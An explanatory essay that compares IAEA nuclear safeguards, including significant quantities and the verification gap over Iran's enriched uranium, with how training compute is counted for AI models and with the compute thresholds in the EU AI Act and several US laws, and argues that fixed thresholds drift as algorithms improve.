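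The IAEA's glossary groups many safeguards measures under containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, containers and other structures that prevent anyone from reaching or moving the material unnoticed. Surveillance means observation by inspectors, cameras or other recording devices. An inspector can also measure the material in a container, close it with a seal and return later to examine the seal, the container and the way the seal was attached. If none of them shows signs of tampering, the earlier measurement still holds. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that records each opening and closing and protects the record with cryptography.

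The IAEA calls the result continuity of knowledge. It is valuable because, unlike accountancy, it does not become less effective as the plant gets larger. A 1% error is 8 kg on 800 kg of material and 80 kg on 8,000 kg, but an intact seal is equally good evidence on a large container and a small one. Continuity is also easy to lose, and once the record has a gap, inspectors have to measure the material again.

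The IAEA developed a much more extensive system at Rokkasho. Inspectors are always present, instruments monitor solutions and radiation inside the plant, and a dedicated computer system compares the readings with the operator's declarations. The agency also checks that the plant's design has not changed. Once a year the operator cleans out the plant, and inspectors verify the whole inventory.

The panel proposes a cheaper system for older reprocessing plants in states with nuclear weapons, where much of the equipment would be very expensive to retrofit. Six to eight random, short-notice inspections a year would replace the permanent inspectors. Operators would have to declare their schedules and the movement of material in advance, and automatic monitors would cover the time between visits. The panel expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%, only slightly worse than at Rokkasho, but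 accepts that the agency might take longer to detect a sudden diversion. It argues that the delay matters much less in a state that already has nuclear weapons.

It is hard to say how far these measures close the gap between 80 kg and 8 kg. Measurement errors combine into a σ in kilograms, but there is no comparable way to quantify the effect of a camera or a possible surprise visit. The IAEA describes its deterrent effect as "essentially non-quantifiable" and offers "credible" rather than absolute assurance. That seems fair, because a state that wanted to take 8 kg would have to defeat several systems at once without knowing which one inspectors would check next. Its risk of being caught is therefore much higher than the 6% chance of detection by the annual balance. But the claim that the agency could detect the loss of one SQ from a large reprocessing plant rests partly on engineering judgement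 about these systems, which outsiders cannot check as they can the arithmetic.

### What a smaller unit would cost

According to Moore, the IAEA tries to inspect often enough that nobody could divert one SQ between visits. He estimates that halving the plutonium SQ would make inspections about twice as frequent, which follows if the amount someone could divert grows in proportion to the time available.

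This rule of thumb does not suit every facility. Halving the SQ would not automatically change the timeliness goals, which depend on how long conversion takes. At Rokkasho, inspectors are always present, so the IAEA could not visit more often and would have to measure more precisely or check more material. The same 80 kg uncertainty would equal twenty SQs instead of ten.

A separate calculation for the store of 1,000 cans gives a similar answer to Moore's. If the SQ were 4 kg, one SQ would fill eight cans instead of sixteen. To keep a 95% chance of finding at least one of those cans, inspectors would have to check about 310 cans instead of 170, an increase of about 80%. "About twice" is therefore a reasonable estimate for facilities of this kind, whether the extra work means more visits or longer ones.

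Japan's two reprocessing plants, Tokai and Rokkasho, accounted for 20% of the IAEA's total inspection effort in 2008, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The panel's cheaper system would take about 200 person-days of inspection a year at $2,000 each, or $400,000. The panel puts this at one-fifth or less of the effort at Rokkasho, so inspecting Rokkasho would cost at least $2 million a year at the same rate. Initial equipment for the cheaper system would cost about $15 million, also about one-fifth of the Rokkasho figure, which implies about $75 million for Rokkasho. If a lower SQ required new measuring systems, the equipment could cost far more than the inspectors' time.

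Moore calls the IAEA chronically underfunded. Member states would have to pay for the additional inspections, and many would also have to undergo them. Cochran reported in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member countries were already keeping inspections less frequent than the goals required. If that is still true, lowering the SQ without increasing the budget would mainly widen the gap between the goals and actual inspections. It would at least make the shortfall visible, but governments that want the agency to find smaller diversions also have to fund the work.

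### Iran's stockpile in significant quantities

Outside the agency, people mostly use the SQ to describe stockpiles, and Iran's is the most prominent current example. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that the IAEA's figure of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, not a current inventory.

At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 264.5 kg of uranium-235. Dividing by 25 kg gives 10.6 SQs, or one SQ for every 41.7 kg of uranium. The true count may be slightly lower, since the IAEA describes the enrichment as "up to" 60%. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, which carries an Associated Press report. His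 number is close to the SQ count, but neither is a forecast of how many weapons Iran could make.

The count also doesn't reflect how far Iran has already enriched the uranium. The same 264.5 kg of uranium-235 would still be 10.6 SQs at 20% enrichment, although Iran would have more work left to reach weapons grade.

Iran had a further 8,599.6 kg of less-enriched uranium, and the IAEA does not know where that is either, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. If its average enrichment were 4%, for example, it would contain about 344 kg of uranium-235, more than the smaller stock does. But the SQ for uranium enriched below 20% is 75 kg of uranium-235, so it would count as only 4.6 SQs.

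Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily. It stopped when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, according to the Persian text of its 13 November 2026 report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Inspectors then visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in Tehran. By November the IAEA (2025) reported inspections at many of the unaffected facilities, but it had no access to the damaged ones. On 20 November Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

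The agency halted all field verification in February 2026, when a new war began. It resumed around the start of June with a routine inspection at Bushehr, according to Grossi's statement to his board, carried in Tabnak's *ادعای گروسی درباره بی اطلاعی از ذخایر اورانیوم ایران* (2026). Inspectors returned to Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes this as their only visit to Iran since the 2025 strikes, which is hard to reconcile with the inspections the agency reported the previous autumn.

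In October Grossi told the Security Council that inspectors were working at Bushehr, where Iran had helped deliver the equipment they needed to verify spent fuel before it was moved to dry storage. RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) also reports him saying that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, but that satellites could not replace access on the ground.

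None of this verifies the 10.6 SQs. The IAEA has an opening stock for June 2025 but no declaration of what has happened to that material since and no measurement of a closing stock, so it cannot calculate a MUF. The timeliness goal for unirradiated HEU is one month. By 18 November 2026 the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the affected sites for about 18 months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

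The November report therefore states that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. Iran says that its programme is peaceful, and its officials argue that the agency cannot blame Iran for the consequences of a military attack on safeguarded sites. They have a point about who caused the gap in the record, but only access to the material can close it.

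The agency is also asking to see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began. They have never been inside, and Libnanews reports that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

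## How training compute is counted and where laws draw the line

A finished AI model is a file of parameters. The file's size depends on the number of parameters, not on how long the developer trained them, so an inspector can't measure training compute from the file the way they can weigh plutonium. Developers have to calculate it from either the model's design or the chips that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, allow either method.

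### Counting from the model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), and the training software then works out how to adjust the parameters to improve it (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives a simple formula:

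training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The same model would reach the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens.

Repeated data counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. A small model can take more compute than a larger one if it trains on enough additional data. In the same set of examples, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

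The formula needs adjusting for some designs, such as "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), outside experts Erben, Negele and colleagues advise counting only the active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU line. Counting all the parameters would give 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

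Long texts also add operations that the formula leaves out, but usually not many. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the study gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP using a detailed calculation.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

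Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their rated speed because they spend time moving data or waiting for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation at 20 to 60% for language models. At 40% utilisation, about 29,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second would take ten days to perform 10^25 operations and 100 days to perform 10^26.

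Each method can be used to check the other. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each rated at 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would need about 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is plausible, since large training runs usually last two to four months.

A chip's rated speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Most AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches to 8 bits can perform about twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same, arguing that precision makes little difference to a model's capabilities for a given number of operations.

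The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in a comparison of 23 models reported in the JRC study. The study therefore recommends requiring developers to report both estimates and comparing their average with the threshold. However, its main text recommends the geometric mean, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 7.2 × 10^24 and 14.4 × 10^24, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

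Instead of double reporting, the European Commission lets a developer use any method it believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, as long as it documents its assumptions. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore be over the 10^25 threshold, because the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. The 30% margin is far larger than the IAEA's 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, but the Commission only needs to know roughly how large the total is, while the IAEA needs to know whether a small part of it is missing.

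### Which operations count

Deciding which computing belongs to a model's training is harder. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and its preamble includes activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission generally counts everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. The JRC study proposes a narrower test that counts an operation if it directly updates the model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

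| Activity | EU guidelines | JRC study's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Counted, including rejected samples | Not counted if other models could use the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not counted | Not counted if other models could use the data |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Not counted | Not counted |
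| Training a separate model that scores outputs | Not counted | Usually not counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not counted | Not counted |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model has produced. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose the samples are equally long and the model that writes them is as large as the one that learns from them. Generating text takes only the forward pass, so the 100 samples take 2 × 100 = 200 units of compute, while training on ten of them takes 6 × 10 = 60. The total is 260, more than four times the 60 that the simple formula gives.

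Erben and colleagues would exclude most of the compute used to generate synthetic data. They point out that a developer can store the data, reuse it for other models or buy it from someone else, and that an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it. They also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. These are good practical objections, but they concede that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation, which left the Commission little room to exclude it altogether.

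The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The exemption is easy to justify for data that a developer finds online. But the wording also seems to cover data that the developer generated and then published, in which case publishing the data would reduce the official compute count without changing the model.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. A model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts also use compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to the JRC study, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took about 10^11, so more than 99% of the compute went into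 play.

Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because the games depended on the program's current skill and would have been much less useful for training a different model. The Commission's general rule seems to lead to the same result. The question of what to count has become more important for language models as developers have used more reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. By contrast, they estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on later stages of training. They say they probably would not have expected this shift a year earlier.

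Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger teacher. The EU guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, although the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs may count as synthetic data generation. A student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore stay below the threshold even if its teacher took 3 × 10^25. This may understate what the student can do, though adding all of the teacher's training compute would exaggerate what the student learned. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 instead covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

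Both the Commission and the JRC study exclude discarded runs. If a training method fails and researchers start again, the finished model contains nothing from the failed run except what they learned. The Commission excludes experiments with synthetic data that fail completely for the same reason. Rejected samples do count, because the developer had to generate them to select the good ones.

The two approaches also differ when a developer combines existing models. Suppose a developer separately trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would add up the training compute, giving 2 × 10^25. The JRC study would use the largest single figure, 2 × 10^24, because combining models doesn't increase their abilities in proportion. The study says that developers could use this rule to hide compute, but that there was no known evidence that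 anyone was likely to do so.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A developer that continues to train its own model must add the new compute to the model's total, even after release. The Commission treats later versions as part of the same model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took, the cutoff is one-third of the relevant legal threshold, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

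If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, another company could add 9 × 10^24, for a total of 3.9 × 10^25, without becoming the model's provider. If the original developer did the same extra training, the Commission would count all of it.

The one-third rule spares many small companies duties they could hardly fulfil, since they often know little about how the original developer trained the model. But the amount of compute used in fine-tuning doesn't reliably indicate how much the model changes. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which specialised training raised a small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. They also describe a later training stage of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on Llama. That stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original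 compute, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

The study would let developers leave minor steps out of detailed accounts as long as those steps add up to less than 20% of the total, but regulators could still ask about a step that worried them. This is sensible for estimating compute, but regulators would have to learn from another source which minor steps to ask about.

### The figures in law

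Most of the laws set their threshold at 10^25 or 10^26, but they attach different consequences to crossing it. The table also includes a California bill that the governor vetoed, because later US laws resemble it.

| Rule | Compute figure | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities", which brings duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | Duties apply since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
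| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government, including safety test results | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26, at a compute cost above $100 million | Safety duties for developers | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Published transparency reports and reports of serious incidents, with further duties for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
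| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports, mainly for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Only the EU treats its figure as a presumption. Under EU rules, a developer must estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts, because companies plan and reserve computing capacity in advance. If the developer expects to pass 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and give its estimate to two significant figures. If it expects to stay below, it must still monitor the total in case later training pushes the model past the threshold.

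When a developer notifies the European Commission, it can contest the presumption by providing evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that the model will not match the most advanced models. The Commission will not exempt a model because of safety measures, since in its view they reduce a risk that the model still poses. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case, and end only when it informs the developer that it has accepted the arguments. The Commission can also place a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations in the same class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

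The executive order had no comparable procedure, because crossing the line mainly led to reporting. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) describes the order as the first actual example of a compute threshold.

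SB 1047 used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The legislature later added the $100 million condition and a rule for fine-tuned versions of covered models. The rule applied if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this compute threshold did not depend on the size of the original model. Pistillo and colleagues trace these changes through the versions of the bill.

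California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, kept the 10^26 figure and dropped the cost condition. Its count includes compute from the original training and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost condition, but amendments in 2026 brought its wording closer to California's.

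The EU also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models are general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more compute than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. These criteria are only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and the Commission would include a model below the threshold if it turned out to be unusually versatile. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source models.

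### Why 10^25 and 10^26

The 10^23 figure has the clearest derivation. The AI Act's preamble describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose, and the Commission looked at how much compute such models take. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the Commission had first proposed 10^22 and raised it after a public consultation. The Commission explained that some of its earlier examples were non-commercial research models, which did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

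Lawmakers published no comparable calculation for the two larger figures. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* (2024) that neither has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their reasoning openly. They think the EU's negotiators probably chose 10^25 to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time.

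The size of the leading models in 2023 supports this. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, released in March of that year, but the JRC study cites a report that the company trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. At the study's typical ranges of two to four months and 20 to 60% utilisation, that many chips would perform between 0.8 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Ninety days at 40% utilisation gives 2.4 × 10^25.

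So when the EU's negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, their threshold was probably just below the leading model's training compute. The US order, from October 2023, set its threshold at about four times this estimate of GPT-4's compute. It may not have covered any existing model, but the study finds that the compute used to train notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate the largest would reach the US threshold in about a year. The EU placed duties on the kind of model that already led the field, while the US government wanted reports on the next generation.

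Models are not known to become dangerous at either threshold. Both numbers are powers of ten, and the EU could have given much the same reasons for choosing 8 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25. The US order set the threshold for biological models at a thousandth of its general threshold, reflecting a judgement that a specialised model could be worrying with less compute, but it did not explain the ratio.

### Options for moving the EU line

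The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, by adopting a delegated act. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think that compute works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 catches too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. Such a wide range is itself a problem, because an office staffed to evaluate 25 models could not evaluate 2,000.

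The study sets out three ways to keep the threshold up to date:

- The threshold could follow the largest known training run automatically, for example at one-tenth of its size. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. This needs little work from officials, but a company could move the line for everyone by announcing a very large run, and smaller developers would find it hard to plan.
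- Officials could review the threshold at fixed intervals. Developers would know when to expect a change, though they might time their training or their disclosures to suit the review. At present growth rates, a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for a doubling of compute.
- A permanent expert body could monitor the field and propose changes whenever necessary. It would build up expertise and could react to a sudden advance, but it would cost more and give developers less certainty.

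The study leans towards the permanent body, with reviews twice a year. It also suggests that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that a rule change does not surprise developers halfway through training.

Whether the EU should raise its threshold depends on what the threshold is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says they are not a fixed level. By that definition, a model that led the field in 2023 can drop out of the class as newer models surpass it, and the threshold should rise as the leading models grow. If the aim is to catch models that could cause serious harm, the arrival of larger models is no reason to stop watching the older ones. Society may have learned to defend itself against the older models, which would justify a higher threshold, but more efficient algorithms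 would justify a lower one. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that science alone cannot settle where the threshold should be, and ask regulators to decide first whether they want early notice of new capabilities or coverage of every model above a given level.

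## Why a fixed compute threshold drifts away from danger

For a given arrangement of fissile material, the multiplication factor *k* reaches 1 at a particular mass, and that mass will be the same in fifty years. Nobody has found an amount of training compute with a similar property. Models trained with more compute are better on average, but they improve gradually, and researchers can't reliably predict how much compute a particular dangerous ability will require. That amount also falls from year to year as developers find more efficient methods.

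### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

A language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls fairly regularly as training compute rises. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. The curve has no sudden change at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP that would mark the start of danger.

Test results look similar when researchers combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

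score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Among models built by the same method, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On the paper's average estimate, ten times the compute adds about 0.39, whether the increase is from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26.

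The score on a single benchmark behaves differently, because the formula describes an S-shaped curve. If a model scores 0.1% on a benchmark with a slope of 10, then on the same estimate a model trained with 14 times as much compute would score about 10%, and one with 14 times as much again about 90%. Someone who had seen only the first model might have concluded that the task was out of reach.

Tasks with many steps also produce sudden rises. If a task has 20 steps, and a model has to get every one right, its chance of finishing depends on its reliability at each step like this:

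| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Heim and Koessler attribute some apparent jumps in ability to scoring that counts only exact answers, which is used because people often care about exact answers rather than approximate ones. This makes little difference to a regulator, since someone planning a cyberattack also needs the whole attack to work.

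A regulator could in principle forecast when the jump will come by tracking the success rate per step, which changes smoothly, but it would need to know how many steps the harmful task has and how many of them a person could do without the model. The number of steps matters because, at 90% per step, a model would finish a 5-step task 59% of the time and a 50-step task 0.5% of the time. Heim and Koessler accept that choosing the right smooth measure is itself a hard problem.

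Erben and colleagues conclude that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on a single one. In their example, only models with about 34 billion parameters used to reach 80% on a set of school mathematics problems, but specialised training later brought a model with 125 million parameters to 63%. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although on some of these, performance improved again as models grew further.

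Companies also aim for different strengths. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one involving images. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ considerably in an ability such as hacking.

### The drift formula

Suppose that a capability first takes T operations to train, and that the compute needed for it falls by a factor g each year. After t years it takes

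T / g^t

operations. The time until it falls to a legal threshold L is ln(T/L) / ln(g). For a capability that starts at 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the California and New York laws, the time until a developer could reproduce it with 10^25, the EU figure, is ln(10) / ln(g).

The result then depends on g. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, which people usually round to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The study measured performance at predicting ordinary text, not at any dangerous task.

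*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates a higher figure in a different way. It first uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability increases with compute when the method stays the same. Any further improvement among leading models must come from better methods, and this was about 0.3 units of capability a year. A developer would have needed about six times as much compute each year to gain that much from compute alone, so g is about 6. But the three families give 4, 5 and 20 when taken separately, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no drift, to 50.

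The highest rates here come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The post estimates how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match something a leading model can already do. Its data give a median of 16× per year, and the 60× in the title is a higher estimate. The forecast for the following year is about 20×, with an 80% confidence interval of 2× to 200×.

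*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reviews published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300. The author's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The table shows the formula's result for each of these values.

| Source | g | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Time across the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 2.1 years | 1.4 to 3.9 years |
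| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years | 7 months to never |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year | 7 months to 3.3 years |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 7 to 10 months | 5 months to 3.3 years |

The last entry in the MIRI row uses the forecast of 2 to 200.

Even the slowest central estimate is fast compared with legislation. The EU's negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, and developers' duties began in August 2025. In those 20 months, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about sixfold at g = 3 and about twentyfold at g = 6.

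The drift also affects efforts to find large training runs by looking for the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a calculation for a model that takes 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train. At g = 3, a developer could match it two years later with about 1,000. According to the same paper, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year. Together, the two rates reduce the cost of a given capability about fifteenfold in two years. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chips, on optimistic assumptions, so the same capability would cost less than $5 million two years later.

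At 0.3 units a year, the capability of new models trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP rises in about 20 months by as much as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The law treats the older and newer models alike if the threshold is fixed.

### How far to trust the rates

Several estimates cluster around a factor of 3 or 4 a year, but their agreement is weak evidence for any of them because they concern such different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three with halving times of 6 to 8 months. One comes from text prediction, one is a guess by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and one comes from prices of openly available models after subtracting the fall in hardware prices.

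The higher estimates also have problems. Many researchers choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Each line often has only a handful of models, and Epoch AI mentions one line that implied a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks, and some test questions leak into training data, so newer models can look more efficient than they are in ordinary use. Published estimates can also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements in the later stages of training.

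A more basic problem is that g may not be one number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), from MIT FutureTech, tested how much particular innovations helped at different scales. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At about 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations together made training only 7.9 times more efficient. The gain grew with scale, and extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the improvement, and a better balance between model size and data accounted for most of the rest.

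Epoch AI converts this result into an efficiency gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in 2.9 years. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure relies on extrapolating the trend by a factor of 100,000. The researchers also did not measure the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks has contributed most of the gains.

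If they are right, a regulator can't just lower the threshold by a fixed percentage each year. Developers have already switched to transformers and can't get that gain again. The compute needed for a capability might then fall slowly for several years and drop tenfold after a single discovery. A threshold lowered at a fixed rate would be too low for most of that time and then suddenly much too high.

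Still, g is unlikely to be close to 1. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train but does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. The results suggest an improvement by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. An annual factor of "several" is well supported, and that alone moves a capability across the gap between the US and EU figures within a few years.

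### Capability that does not come from the training run

The drift formula covers only training compute. A model can also do better if it spends more compute on each answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. The EU threshold does not count the compute spent on answers.

The amounts are small compared with training. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as many to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. If it solves a hard problem in 1% of independent attempts, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. At 100,000 tokens each, they take about 4 × 10^18 operations, or less than four hours on one A100 chip at its rated speed. Repetition helps most when the user can easily tell which attempt worked, as with software that either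 runs or does not, and much less when checking each attempt takes a laboratory experiment.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post on the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses o1 as evidence against the Californian bill SB 1047. The bill's sponsors wanted it to cover the next generation of leading models, but the first two o1 models probably fell below its threshold of 10^26 operations. The post calls the bill outdated before it could become law.

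Improvements made after the main training run can also be large. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU line, could then perform like an unimproved one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. They suggest that regulators could allow for future techniques by setting the threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would. They also expect the largest models to stay ahead, because developers can apply the same techniques to them. That helps if the aim is to find the most capable models, but whether a model is dangerous depends more on what it can do than on how it ranks against others.

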